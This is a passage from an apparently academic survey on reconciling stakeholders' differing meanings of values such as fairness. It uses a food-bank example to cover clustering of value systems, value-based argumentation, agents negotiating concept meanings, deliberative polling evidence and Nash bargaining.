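|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 45 | 11 |
| Median | 8 | 2 |
| Upper quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | not needed |

The 45 groups were less varied than one might expect, because one was large and most were very small, many with a single member. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues preferred the eight groups, which fitted people nearly as well and were easier to interpret. The eight groups wanted very different things. One ranked becoming a major energy supplier for the Netherlands best of the six policies, and another ranked it worst.

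It is uncertain how far these groups reflect different understandings of a value. In *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022) gave every resident the same starting matrix of which values were relevant to which policies. A program then deleted entries that seemed to conflict with the reasons a resident wrote. Two residents who wrote very little could therefore look alike even if they understood "leadership" or "cooperation" differently.

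One group of countries, mainly Eastern European but including Italy and Portugal, leaned towards religiosity, while the other, mainly Western European, leaned towards permissiveness. According to the paper, the more religious group judged both divorce and adoption by same-sex couples more favourably. This is the opposite of what one would expect, so the labels on the two matrices may have been swapped.

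### Why smaller groups score better

In both studies, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that people's utilities improved substantially compared with a single consensus. Utility here is the negative of the loss in the formula above, so its maximum is 0, reached when the agreement exactly matches a person's own scores. It measures how little people had to move from their own scores, not whether they liked the agreement or any decision based on it.

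Dividing stakeholders into smaller groups almost automatically raises their total utility. When a group splits in two, both halves could keep the old agreement, so the total can't fall if each half chooses the agreement that suits it best. At the food bank, the total is −3.01 if all three stakeholders adopt the mean scores (leaving out the adjustment for weights, since there is only one value). It rises to −0.18 if the volunteers and the council share a grounding and the charity keeps its own, and to 0 if all three keep their own, although no household receives more food in either case.

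The comparison with older methods has a similar bias. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues compared their agreements with those produced by p-distance merging at p = 1 and p = ∞. Their method minimises squared distances, and they also graded the results by squared distance, so their method would have had the higher total even with everyone in one group. A better test would be to show residents their group's agreement and ask whether they accept it.

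### One meaning and several sets of weights

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also divide a society into groups, but their groups all share one grounding and differ only in how they weight the values. In the 2025 paper, they applied this to 388 Swiss train travellers, who had each chosen between two trips nine times. The values were saving time, saving money and comfort. The algorithm assigns each traveller to the set of weights that best predicts their choices, adjusts each set to fit the travellers assigned to it, and repeats.

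One set of weights correctly predicted 80.7% of an average traveller's choices, while three sets predicted 84.5%. About 262 travellers belonged to a group that cared almost entirely about comfort, 88 to one that cared mostly about time, and 38 to one that cared mostly about money.

The shared grounding had a coherence of 1, the maximum, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had written the definitions themselves, without asking the travellers what comfort meant to them. They counted a trip as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains, and attributed this view to every traveller. In a further test, they stopped giving priority to matching their definitions, and a single set of weights then predicted 89.5% of choices. Loosening the definitions helped more than adding two groups. This suggests that the definitions missed something the travellers cared about, but it isn't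 evidence that the travellers disagreed with one another about comfort, because a freer model usually fits better.

The 2026 paper by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extends the method to sequences of actions, using two simulations. In one, 15 firefighters balance professional practice against saving lives at all costs. In the other, 28 drivers balance reaching their destination, pedestrian safety and a comfortable ride. The learned value systems matched 96.8% of the firefighters' preferences and 90.8% of the drivers'. But the researchers gave all the agents in each simulation the same grounding, so the results indicate how well the method recovers a shared meaning where one exists, but not how often real people share one.

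Assuming a shared meaning is safest for values close to a measurable quantity, such as travel time. It is also reasonable in professions that teach their members a common definition, although a patient may not share the doctors' idea of autonomy. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that the assumption may fail in multicultural societies. Where it fails, their method would treat differences in meaning as differences in weight, which is the mistake the onlooker made about the volunteer and the council officer.

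People can test the assumption before relying on it, because the method lets them ask everyone which of two options better serves a particular value. They should compare the answers directly as well as calculate coherence. A low coherence can reflect poor learning rather than disagreement. In the driving simulation, the learned grounding for comfort had a coherence of only 0.75 even though the agents agreed completely. Coherence is also an average, so a high figure can hide a small minority who rank every pair the opposite way.

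### Splitting the label

A group that doesn't share a meaning can sometimes create one by changing its vocabulary, as when Abia and colleagues split "security" into "public security" and "private security". They recommend one label for each cluster of interpretations. The linking method could find the clusters, and people could then name them. Everyone could give some weight to every label, so nobody would have to belong to only one group.

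Splitting a label means doing most of the work at the start. Abia and colleagues note that finding labels with an agreed meaning is hard, but that once they are found, estimating people's value systems is easier because only the weights are unknown.

The new labels can be disputed too. A gun owner might say that armed citizens deter criminals and so promote public security as well. Splitting a value can also change how much it counts. If an organiser gives five values equal weights, security gets 20% of the total. If the organiser then splits security in two and weights all six labels equally, the two kinds of security together get 33%. People who want a value to count for more would then have a reason to ask for it to be split.

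### Leaving the value out

Abia and colleagues propose another simple solution, a partial consensus that leaves out any value on which people's scores vary too much. At the food bank, the average variance of the fairness scores is 0.33, so a threshold of 0.3 would exclude fairness and a threshold of 0.4 would include it. Even at 0.4, the volunteers could force fairness out by exaggerating their scores to 1, −1 and −1, which would raise the average variance to 0.62.

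Leaving a value out favors the remaining values, which then determine every decision. Suppose the food bank's instructions mention both fairness and thrift. With fairness excluded, the software would allocate parcels by household size because that wastes less food, even if no one cared much about waste. It would be safer for the software to refer any decision involving the missing value to a person.

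The stakeholders could also apply the threshold to individual options. They all agree that serving the volunteers' friends first is unfair, so the software could rule that out and leave the three disputed policies to people.

### Decisions that bind everyone

Separate groundings work well when each group can act on its own. A travel app can recommend the quickest train to one passenger and the cheapest to another. But the residents of Súdwest-Fryslân were advising on one municipality's energy policy. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest the government could adopt different policies in areas where one group has a large majority. That might work for letting residents generate their own power, but one village can't decide whether the whole municipality becomes a major supplier for the country.

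The food bank could open two counters, one with equal parcels and one that puts the poorest first, but it would then have to divide the week's food between them. Dividing it by the number of households at each counter would follow the volunteers' idea of fairness, and dividing it by need would follow the charity's, so the original dispute would return. The households would also have to live with groundings that other people had chosen.

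### Limits that reward stubbornness

A person who sets a limit close to zero links to almost nobody, keeps their own value system, and gets the highest possible utility. The method therefore gives people no reason to compromise unless belonging to a larger group brings some other benefit. Some ways of dividing resources would reward splitting up. If the food bank gave every group an equal share of the food, the council could leave the group it forms with the volunteers and control a third of the food by itself, instead of sharing control of half.

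People who stay in a group can gain by misreporting their weights. If Friend 1 claimed to give safety a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.2, and all four friends still formed one group, the agreed safety score for the private car would rise from 3.1 to 5.6, but Friend 1 would have less influence over power and tradition. Liscio and colleagues call for procedures that encourage truthful reports. These would have to cover limits and weights as well as scores.

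### Sorting people for campaigns

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the groups could help design marketing or electoral campaigns aimed at people with particular policy preferences. They expect residents who want to generate their own energy to favour a self-sufficient local economy, and those who would leave energy to the market to have a more global outlook. A campaigner could use such profiles to promise "security" to two groups that mean opposite things by it, possibly without either group noticing.

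The residents had explained their reasons so that their municipality could use them to choose an energy policy. Liscio and colleagues argue that people must consent to having their values inferred and need a way to challenge the results. A resident's consent to advise the municipality does not cover a political party using the same answers to win votes.

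## Arguing about what the value means

The linking method moves people towards one another's scores without anybody giving them a reason to move, and the merging formulas take each stakeholder's grounding as given. But people sometimes change what they mean by a value because they hear a good objection. A volunteer might score equal parcels at 0.6, then at 0.2 after somebody mentions that a family of six has to divide its parcel among six people. The formulas can use either score, so a group that prefers the considered one has to argue before applying them.

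### Which arguments survive

Many computer models of argument build on Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung defines an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a record of which attack which, leaving out their content. A set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks another and its members attack every argument that attacks one of them. A preferred extension is an admissible set that can't be enlarged without becoming inadmissible, and it represents a position that someone could reasonably hold.

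If the attacks never run in a circle, there is only one such position, and it is easy to find by accepting every argument that nothing attacks, rejecting whatever those arguments attack, and repeating with the rest. If the attacks do run in a circle, there may be a choice of positions. In Dung's example, one argument is that Richard Nixon was a pacifist, since he was a Quaker, and the other is that he was not, since he was a Republican. Each attacks the other, so a person could defend either, and a cautious person would accept neither.

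Suppose the food bank's stakeholders have made three arguments so far:

| Argument | Value it rests on | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal parcels:** everyone in the queue should get the same. | sameness | Poorest first |
| **Poorest first:** food should go where the need is greatest. | need | Equal parcels |
| **No inquiries:** residents can't check a rule that depends on people's private finances. | checkability | Poorest first |

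Nothing attacks No inquiries, so it survives and defeats Poorest first. Equal parcels then has no remaining attacker, so it survives too. The charity would object to this result. It might well agree that residents can't check a family's finances, but it thinks hunger matters more.

### Attacks that fail for some audiences

Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* allows for this reply. In the framework, each argument promotes a value, and each audience ranks the values. An argument defeats one it attacks unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value higher, so a sound attack can still fail.

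Bench-Capon's main example concerns Hal, a diabetic who loses his insulin through no fault of his own and takes some from the house of Carla, another diabetic. One argument, based on the value of life, is that people may use others' property to save their own lives. Two more are based on the value of property. The first is that Hal infringed Carla's rights, and the second is that he didn't infringe them if he compensates her. Whether people put life or property first, they conclude that Hal may take the insulin and should pay for it. They disagree only when someone adds that a person too poor to pay should not have to die, so payment can't be a condition. Those who put life first then drop the duty to pay, while those who put property first keep it.

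At the food bank, the volunteers rank sameness first, the council checkability and the charity need. For the charity, both attacks on Poorest first now fail, so it accepts that argument alongside No inquiries. The volunteers and the council still accept Equal parcels. So far the model has only described their disagreement. But suppose the charity makes two more arguments:

- **Family of six:** equal parcels leave each member of a large family with less than a person living alone. This rests on sameness and attacks Equal parcels.
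- **By size:** parcels should match the size of the household, so that every person gets the same. This also rests on sameness. It attacks Equal parcels and Poorest first, and both attack it in return, because the food bank can follow only one policy.

Family of six and Equal parcels rest on the same value, so no ranking of values can block the attack, and Equal parcels falls for everybody. The outcomes are:

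| Audience | Policy after three arguments | Policy after five |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers (sameness first) | Equal parcels | Parcels by household size |
| Council (checkability first) | Equal parcels | Parcels by household size |
| Charity (need first) | Priority for the poorest | Priority for the poorest |

The mean of the stakeholders' scores also favoured parcels by household size, but here two of the three have a reason to prefer them.

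A new argument can change the result. The volunteers could answer that they serve whoever is standing in the queue, and that how a family divides its food is its own business. If that answer stands, Equal parcels and By size attack each other and both rest on sameness, so no ranking of values can decide between them. The council could add that equal parcels are the easiest rule to check, which would be enough for the council itself to favour them again.

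Facts can also change the outcome. Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience must rank highest, since denying a fact because one dislikes it is wishful thinking. Suppose poor households already carry a council discount card that anyone at the counter can see. That fact defeats the argument No inquiries for every audience. If the other four arguments stand, the council must choose between By size and Poorest first, so it has to say whether it ranks sameness above need. It did not have to do that before.

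Bench-Capon quotes the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who counted "the meaning to be given to values" among the things people argue about. His framework represents only how values are ranked. To use it for a dispute over the word "fair", somebody has to split the word into sameness, checkability and need, which turns a conflict of groundings into a conflict of weights. Somebody must also decide which value each argument promotes. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Value-based Argumentation* ties arguments to values through a standard form of argument, but the stakeholders could still disagree about how to fill it in.

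### Software agents that argue over a definition

A few researchers have built software agents that argue about the definition itself. Ontañón and Plaza, in *Concept Convergence in Empirical Domains*, imagine two experts who have collected marine sponges in different seas and want a shared definition of each order of sponge. They call this task concept convergence. Each agent has its own collection of sponges, already sorted into orders, and the two then proceed as follows:

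1. Each agent learns a definition from its own sponges. A definition is a list of rules, such as "sponges that grow in branches and have large skeletal spines belong to Axinellidae".
2. The agents exchange definitions and measure how well they match. Each divides the number of its sponges that both definitions cover by the number that at least one covers, and the lower of the two results counts. If 40 sponges fall under both definitions and 50 under at least one, the convergence is 0.8.
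3. An agent tests the other's rules on its own sponges. If a rule does badly, the agent attacks it with a narrower rule that points to the opposite conclusion or, failing that, with a single counterexample.
4. The other agent defends the rule with a further argument or withdraws it and learns a replacement. Each agent adds the counterexamples it receives to its own collection.
5. They take turns until the definitions match closely enough or nobody has a new attack.

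Ontañón and Plaza divided 280 sponges from three orders at random between two agents and averaged the results of ten runs. An agent's confidence in a rule is (sponges the rule classifies correctly + 1) ÷ (sponges it covers + 2). Agents accepted a rule only if its confidence was at least 0.75, and their definitions counted as matching once convergence reached 0.95. Precision is the share of sponges covered by a definition that belong to the order, and recall is the share of the order that the definition covers. In each cell with an arrow, the first figure is for agents that learned alone and the second is for agents that argued.

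| Order | Precision | Recall | Convergence | Examples sent | Rules sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axinellidae | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.80 → 0.89 | 10.7 | 15.6 |
| Hadromerida | 0.89 → 0.92 | 0.91 → 0.96 | 0.78 → 0.97 | 18.5 | 32.6 |
| Astrophorida | 0.97 → 0.98 | 0.97 → 0.99 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 4.1 | 9.7 |

The agents brought their definitions closer together while exchanging only a small part of their collections. For Hadromerida, their precision was higher than that of a single agent that learned from all 280 sponges (0.85). But for Axinellidae, arguing did not make the definitions more accurate, and the average convergence stayed below the target.

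Adrian and Plaza observe in *Agent-based agreement over concept meaning using contrast sets* that a word's meaning depends on the words around it. When a customer asks a furniture shop for one armchair and four chairs, "chairs" means chairs without arms, although an armchair is normally a kind of chair. The words that divide up a domain in a particular setting form a contrast set. One of their agents knows only "stool" and "chair", and the other knows only "chair" and "armchair". When they see an armchair, the first calls it a chair and the second calls it an armchair. The first asks what makes it an armchair, learns that it has arms and a back, and divides its old category of chairs in two. After the second agent learns "stool" in the same way, both use all three words the same way. They store the result as a new contrast set for that setting and keep their old ones, so they have reached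 a context-indexed grounding by talking.

If the agents use different words for the same thing, such as "armchair" and "recliner", the one that asks first adopts the other's word. This rule is harmless when they disagree only about a name, but it would be a poor way to decide who gets food.

In *A formal framework for inter-agents dialogue to reach an agreement*, Morge, Secq and Routier add a way to rank competing definitions. In their example, a visitor to a Paris trade fair asks a guide for a suitable transport service. The guide suggests the metro because it goes to the right hall, but the visitor thinks a suitable service must go anywhere in Paris, as a taxi does. Each agent ranks the supporting claims by importance, and a definition is only as strong as its lowest-ranked claim. A definition that relies on an agent's first, second and sixth most important claims therefore loses to one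 that relies on the third and fourth. In a later version, *Debating over heterogeneous descriptions* (2007), Morge and Routier judge a definition by its highest-ranked claim, which would reverse that result.

The guide gives way because the program ranks the visitor's claims above the guide's. In the later version, a customer takes "free software" to mean non-proprietary software, while a provider takes it to mean software that costs nothing. The customer wins, again because the provider defers to the customer. Such deference may be sensible when one party is there to serve the other, but the food bank's stakeholders don't agree about who should defer to whom.

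### When the parties dispute the examples

These systems are little help to people who disagree about the examples. The sponge agents can correct each other because both treat the sponges' labels as correct. A sponge labelled Hadromerida in one agent's examples counts against the other's rule for Axinellidae, and neither agent has a preference about which order it belongs to. At the food bank, the volunteers consider a week of equal parcels an example of fairness, while the charity considers it a counterexample.

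Suppose each side has records of ten such weeks, which the volunteers label fair and the charity labels unfair. If they exchanged all of them under Ontañón and Plaza's protocol, each side would have 20 weeks, half with each label. The rule "equal parcels are fair" would have a confidence of (10 + 1) ÷ (20 + 2) = 0.5, and so would the opposite rule. Both are below 0.75, so the two sides would stop disagreeing about equal parcels only because neither could still hold a view about them.

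Adrian (2019), in *A Computational Model for Mutual Intelligibility in Argumentation-Based Multiagent Systems*, removes part of this difficulty. Adrian objects to treating the labels on examples as fixed and lets the agents change them while they talk. The aim is mutual intelligibility, and Adrian reports that the agents can resolve any combination of the disagreements in the model. The volunteers and the charity could understand each other perfectly by adopting fair-1 and fair-3 as separate words, but they would still want the food to go to different households.

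### Starting from cases that everybody accepts

People who dispute some examples may still agree about others. All three stakeholders think it unfair for a volunteer to save the best tins for a cousin, and they might also agree about many less obvious cases. They may be able to reason from these cases to the disputed ones.

Lawyers do something similar when a statute contains a contested word. Walton, Sartor and Macagno (2016), in *An Argumentation Framework for Contested Cases of Statutory Interpretation*, turn the traditional methods of interpreting statutes into argument schemes, which are patterns that support a conclusion unless somebody finds a good reason against it. In one scheme, a word should be given its ordinary meaning unless there is a reason to read it differently. Others are based on a technical meaning, a precedent, an analogy or the purpose of the law. Walton and colleagues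 then weigh the arguments for and against each reading.

Suppose the food bank's founding deed requires it to "distribute food fairly to residents in hardship". If most residents would take "fairly" to mean equally, the word's ordinary meaning favours the volunteers, though the deed's purpose of relieving hardship favours the charity. Last winter the food bank also set a precedent by giving double parcels to households with a new baby, and nobody objected. The charity says those households got more because their needs were greater, and argues by analogy for putting the poorest first. The volunteers say the households got more because they had an extra person to feed, and accept at most that larger households should get more.

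So people can agree about a case but disagree about what it is an example of. In an earlier paper on the same schemes, Sartor, Walton and Macagno (2014) note that settling conflicts between interpretive arguments may require further arguments. In court, a judge has the authority to end this process, but nobody at the food bank has that authority unless the stakeholders appoint someone.

Two recent experiments tested case-based methods with people. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) compared decisions based on written rules with decisions based on precedents. Thirty-five people from three Reddit communities decided whether moderators should keep or remove comments. Another 60 people, in two groups with different experiences of online abuse, rated how toxic posts were. In the precedent condition, software found the 15 past cases most similar to each new one. Participants marked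 which of them applied, and the outcomes of those cases determined the decision.

Precedents brought decisions closer to each group's past judgements than written rules did. In four of the five groups, accuracy was 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points higher with precedents, and 20.8 to 32.9 points higher when a language model replaced the human participants. The exception was a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, whose moderators tolerate a good deal of ambiguity.

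In the four groups that improved, precedents helped only when they were binding. Participants who could read the past cases but decide as they liked did no better than people using rules. This suggests that the method works by limiting personal judgement more than by informing it. Chen and Zhang measured whether a group's decisions matched its earlier ones, not whether the groups moved closer together, so the method grounds each group in its own past decisions. A program that followed the volunteers' precedents would therefore reproduce the volunteers' idea of fairness very accurately.

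In *PolicyCraft*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether cases help people with different views write a rule together. PolicyCraft is a website where a group drafts policies and attaches concrete cases to them. For each case, users record whether the current wording would allow it and vote separately on whether it should be allowed. If most people want to forbid something that the wording allows, the site suggests changing the wording. If they are divided over the case itself, rewording alone won't help, but they can discuss the case on its own page.

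In a three-day study, 68 students in two university classes wrote policies on using generative AI in their courses. Kuo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of each class to PolicyCraft and the rest to a version without its case features. At the end, each group voted on its own policies. Entropy measures how divided the votes were, from 0 (everyone voted the same way) to 1 (an even split).

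| | Class 1, without cases | Class 1, PolicyCraft | Class 2, without cases | Class 2, PolicyCraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Policies written | 31 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Policies with majority support | 7 (23%) | 14 (74%) | 7 (37%) | 8 (73%) |
| Average entropy | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

PolicyCraft users also found it easier to understand why others agreed or disagreed. They made 32% of their edits in response to a case someone else had shared, compared with 19% in the other groups. Students from outside the two classes, who didn't know how each set of policies had been written, saw no significant difference in quality. Some thought the PolicyCraft policies were clearer, and others thought they were too detailed to remember.

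The results are encouraging, but they come from only two PolicyCraft groups, in courses taught by two of the researchers. The groups without cases also lacked the site's AI assistants, so the cases may not explain the whole difference. And the students weren't divided into groups with opposing definitions of a value. PolicyCraft compares a policy's wording with the majority's vote on each case, so if the food bank used it, the volunteers and the council could outvote the charity on every disputed case. The charity would at least know that it had lost because the others disagreed with it about how to treat the poorest households, not because the policy was badly worded.

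### Agreeing on what the question is

Talking may be useful even if people still want different things, because it can help them agree on what is at stake. In *Two Concepts of Agreement* (2002), the philosopher Christian List calls this meta-agreement and distinguishes it from substantive agreement, in which people favour the same option. Two stakeholders might agree, for example, that the question is how much need should count, but give different answers.

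Meta-agreement matters because it can make majority voting work. Suppose one stakeholder ranks three policies in the order equal parcels, household size, poorest first. A second ranks them household size, poorest first, equal parcels, and a third ranks them poorest first, equal parcels, household size. Majorities of two to one then prefer equal parcels to household size, household size to poorest first, and poorest first to equal parcels, so every policy loses to another. This cannot happen with an odd number of voters if their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be placed on a common line so that each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. With three options, it is enough that nobody ranks the middle one last.

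List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested for this effect in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). They used data from Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of people answer questions, read balanced material, talk in moderated groups and then answer again. For each issue, they measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. That share tended to rise after the discussions, especially on issues that had received little public attention and among people who seemed to have learned most. People did not generally come to favour the same option, so the rise wasn't just a result of ordinary agreement.

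*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), by Cynthia Farrar and colleagues, describes a Deliberative Poll in New Haven, Connecticut, that helps to separate the effect of talking from that of reading and preparing. Half the participants discussed an airport expansion first and the sharing of tax revenue between towns second, and the other half did the reverse. Comparing the halves partway through showed that discussion itself had an effect, and that this effect was larger for revenue sharing, the less familiar issue. Discussion may therefore help less in a long-running dispute about a familiar value than in a new one.

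Valeria Ottonelli and Daniele Porello criticise the theory behind these studies in *On the Elusive Notion of Meta-Agreement* (2013). For discussion to produce single-peaked preferences as List suggests, people must settle on one dimension, agree on where each option lies along it, and rank the options by that dimension alone. Ottonelli and Porello argue that these conditions are very demanding and leave little room for pluralism. A group that met them would already have given up much of its disagreement about which considerations matter.

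The food bank's stakeholders already have the single-peaked preferences that meta-agreement is supposed to produce, but they don't agree on what the question is. None of them puts parcels based on household size last, so their preferences are single-peaked with that option in the middle. Yet the volunteers care about sameness, the council about checkability and the charity about need. Equal parcels would beat either alternative by two votes to one, and the charity could still say that the vote was on the wrong question. Higher single-peakedness in a poll is therefore only indirect evidence that people have come to understand the issue in the same way.

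### Polarization and dominant speakers

Discussion can also change people's minds for bad reasons. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Small groups from each city discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberal groups became more liberal on all three issues, the conservative groups became more conservative, and opinions within the groups became more alike. If the volunteers discussed fairness among themselves before meeting the charity, they too might arrive with a firmer and narrower idea of fairness.

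The Colorado groups were deliberately made up of like-minded people. Deliberative Polls assign people to groups at random and give them moderators and balanced material. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn examined 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue, drawn from 21 such polls. They found no regular or strong tendency for groups to become more extreme or more alike, or to move towards the views of their socially advantaged members. Fishkin invented the Deliberative Poll, so the study isn't independent, but the contrast with Colorado is plausible because people in a mixed group hear arguments against their own side.

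Who gets to speak also depends on how the group decides. Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker asked 94 groups of five people to choose a principle for distributing income, a task close to defining fairness. They report in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012) that women generally spoke less than men and had less influence. The gap disappeared in groups with few women that had to decide unanimously, and in groups with many women that decided by majority rule.

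If the same is true of other outnumbered people, the charity would get a better hearing at the food bank if decisions had to be unanimous. But requiring unanimity would also give every stakeholder a veto, and anyone with a veto can hold out for a better deal without a better argument.

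## Negotiating a meaning, or a rule without an agreed meaning

Stakeholders can negotiate a deal without agreeing on what a value means, as long as each side prefers the deal to having none. Instead of trying to convince the volunteers that fairness depends on need, the charity could offer to drop its demand for income checks if they stop insisting on identical parcels. The volunteers might accept and still think identical parcels would be fairer.

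The stakeholders can negotiate either an official meaning of "fair", which the food bank would then apply to everything it shares out, or a rule for the weekly parcels, which they could adopt without defining the word.

### Wanting a shared meaning, but a different one

In *Meaning Negotiation*, Warglien and Gärdenfors use "negotiation" only for cases where the parties also have conflicting interests, although people often use the word for any process that ends in a shared meaning. The economist Thomas Schelling called these situations mixed-motive games, because everyone gains from agreeing but each prefers a different agreement. For example, forest owners, environmentalists and government officials have each pushed for their own definition of "natural forest", because the definition has economic and legal consequences.

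Warglien and Gärdenfors use the example of two people who need a common meaning for "strong beer". Both think of strength as a combination of bitterness and alcohol, and each person's ideal meaning is a point on a graph with those two axes. The further a proposed meaning lies from that point, the less the person gains by accepting it, and beyond some distance they would rather disagree. The meanings a person can accept therefore fill a circle. If the two circles overlap, a deal is possible. It should lie on the straight line between the two ideals, since both would gain by moving from any other point towards that line.

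Warglien and Gärdenfors use an idea from the economist Frederik Zeuthen to predict where on the line the negotiators will settle. At each stage, the person less willing to risk a breakdown concedes, so people who would mind a breakdown less get more of what they want. Some experiments fit this. When pairs of players had to develop a common code for a set of objects, those who signalled early that they were stubborn tended to impose their own code. People talking to a computer tended to adopt its vocabulary. But the people in these experiments were choosing labels, and they might be less willing to give way over fairness.

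If the circles don't overlap, the two drinkers may still agree on a range of bitterness and, separately, on a range of alcohol. Warglien and Gärdenfors call this a partial agreement. It may keep the conversation going, but every beer within both ranges lies outside at least one person's circle.

Negotiation can also destroy agreement that already exists. In a game by LiCalzi and Maagli, two people must divide a disc of cases into two categories with a single straight line. Each starts with a preferred line and controls one end of the shared one. If their preferred lines cross, each pulls their own end toward their preferred line, and the resulting line puts some cases in a category that both think is wrong. The food bank's stakeholders could guard against this by first writing down what they agree on, such as that it is unfair to serve the volunteers' friends first.

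### Software agents that settle their own vocabulary

Programmers have a version of this problem when agents built by different companies exchange messages. Reed, Norman and Jennings (2002), in *Negotiating the Semantics of Agent Communication Languages*, compared three definitions of the message with which one agent informs another of something. Two require the sender to believe the information, and the third doesn't. Since each definition suits some circumstances, Reed and colleagues would let the agents choose one before they do business. The agents need a common way to describe definitions, which is hard to build. They then vote in rounds:

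1. Each agent proposes a definition or passes.
2. The most popular proposal joins the shared vocabulary. The agents take turns at having the casting vote in a tie.
3. The process ends when every agent passes in the same round.

A stubborn agent can get any definition into the vocabulary by proposing it again and again. For instance, a buyer might propose a kind of "offer" that binds the seller on acceptance but leaves the buyer free to look for a better price. Reed and colleagues think this would gain the buyer little, because sellers could refuse to deal on those terms.

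They admit that such refusals can end in an impasse. Suppose two people could choose whether Scottish or English law governs the sale of a house in Berwick, near the border. The buyer prefers Scottish law, which makes an accepted offer binding, and the seller prefers English law, which still lets a seller take a higher offer. If neither is desperate, the sale could fall through before they discuss the price.

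At the food bank, this procedure could add fair-1, fair-2 and fair-3 to the vocabulary, but the stakeholders would still have to bargain over which of them the software should use.

### The food bank as a Nash bargain

The mathematician John Nash proposed a standard solution to bargaining problems in 1950. It needs two numbers for each stakeholder j:

- **u_j(e)** is what option e is worth to j. Here it is j's fairness score for the policy.
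- **d_j** is the disagreement value, which is what j gets if the talks fail.

The difference, u_j(e) − d_j, is j's gain from the deal. Nobody will accept a negative gain. Among the options that remain, the Nash solution is the one with the largest product of gains:

product = (u_1 − d_1) × (u_2 − d_2) × (u_3 − d_3)

Say the food bank will close until the stakeholders agree, and that this is worth −0.5 to each of them. Their gains are:

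| Policy | Volunteers | Council | Charity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal parcels | 1.1 | 1.1 | −0.5 | rejected by the charity |
| Parcels by household size | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Priority for the poorest | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.06 |

The charity would rather see the food bank close than hand out equal parcels. Of the other two policies, allocating parcels by household size wins easily.

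Nash argued for multiplying the gains because, when two parties can also settle on a mixture of options, no other method meets four conditions. The result must not be worse for everyone than some alternative. Parties in identical positions must do equally well. Removing an option the parties would not have chosen must not change the result, and neither must measuring one party's scores on a different scale. The last condition is useful here because the stakeholders' scores may not be comparable. If the volunteers doubled all their scores and their disagreement value, every product would double and the same policy would win.

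By Zeuthen's reasoning, the charity would concede because it has more to lose from failure and so would accept less risk of it than the council. The council gains 1.0 from household size and 0.2 from priority for the poorest, so it would accept up to an 80% risk of failure before conceding. The charity gains 1.5 from priority for the poorest and 0.7 from household size, so its limit is (1.5 − 0.7)/1.5, or 53%. The result also depends on who is negotiating. If the charity faced only the volunteers, whose limit is 50%, the volunteers would concede and the poorest would come first.

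### The power to walk away

Now suppose a church offers the charity a hall, some shelves and a van. The charity could then run its own service, which it values at 0.3. Parcels by household size would leave it 0.1 worse off than that, so it rejects them. Only priority for the poorest is left, with a product of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.028. The volunteers and the council accept it because they still prefer it to closure. Priority for the poorest already has the larger product once the charity's alternative is worth more than about 0.11, even though the charity would still accept parcels by household size at that point.

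Switching between policies would soften this effect. If each stakeholder cares only about the average score over the year, the original bargain gives about 51 weeks of parcels by household size and one week of equal parcels. With the church's offer, the bargain gives about 22 weeks of parcels by household size and 30 weeks of priority for the poorest.

The same tactic would work less well for the volunteers. If they had an alternative worth 0, they would reject both household size and priority for the poorest. The charity would still reject equal parcels, so the talks would fail. Stakeholders can also bluff, since the charity only needs the others to believe it has a hall.

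The church's offer changed the official meaning of "fair" by making it easier for the charity to walk away, but it did not change what fairness required. The households were as hungry as before, and the charity's case for putting need first was no stronger or weaker. Rawls thought that "to each according to his threat advantage" was not a conception of justice. However, an agreement that ignored the church's offer might not last, since the charity could leave whenever it liked. Bargaining can therefore help keep the food bank open, but it is a poor guide to what fairness requires.

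### Agreeing on a rule

The calculation would be the same if the stakeholders negotiated only a rule for the parcels, but they would commit themselves to less. A charity that accepts "fair means the same for every person" also has to apply that meaning when the food bank hands out coats or Christmas presents, while one that accepts "parcels will match household size" has agreed only to how parcels are divided.

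Montes and colleagues propose something similar for software agents whose designers have given them different goals for the same value. For equality, one agent's goal might be a low Gini index, a standard measure of how unevenly wealth is spread. The agents simulate what would happen under a proposed norm, a rule that uses rewards or punishments to make some actions more likely. Each agent judges the outcome by its own goal, and together they choose the norms for everyone without having to agree on what equality means. Montes and colleagues accept that the chosen norms may conflict with some agents' values. They haven't tested the proposal in an experiment.

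Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues (2021), in *Nova*, built an agent that bargains over norms and tested it with people. Their example is a hospital that cares most about patients' privacy and a government agency that cares most about national security. A norm states who may, must or must not do something, under what condition, and to whom they are accountable. The two sides take turns, and at each turn a side can accept the latest offer, replace it with another or walk out. A typical exchange runs as follows:

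1. The agency proposes that all its staff may see patients' records at any time.
2. The hospital proposes that they may not see them at all.
3. The agency asks for access only when a case concerns national security.
4. The hospital limits that access to a single officer.

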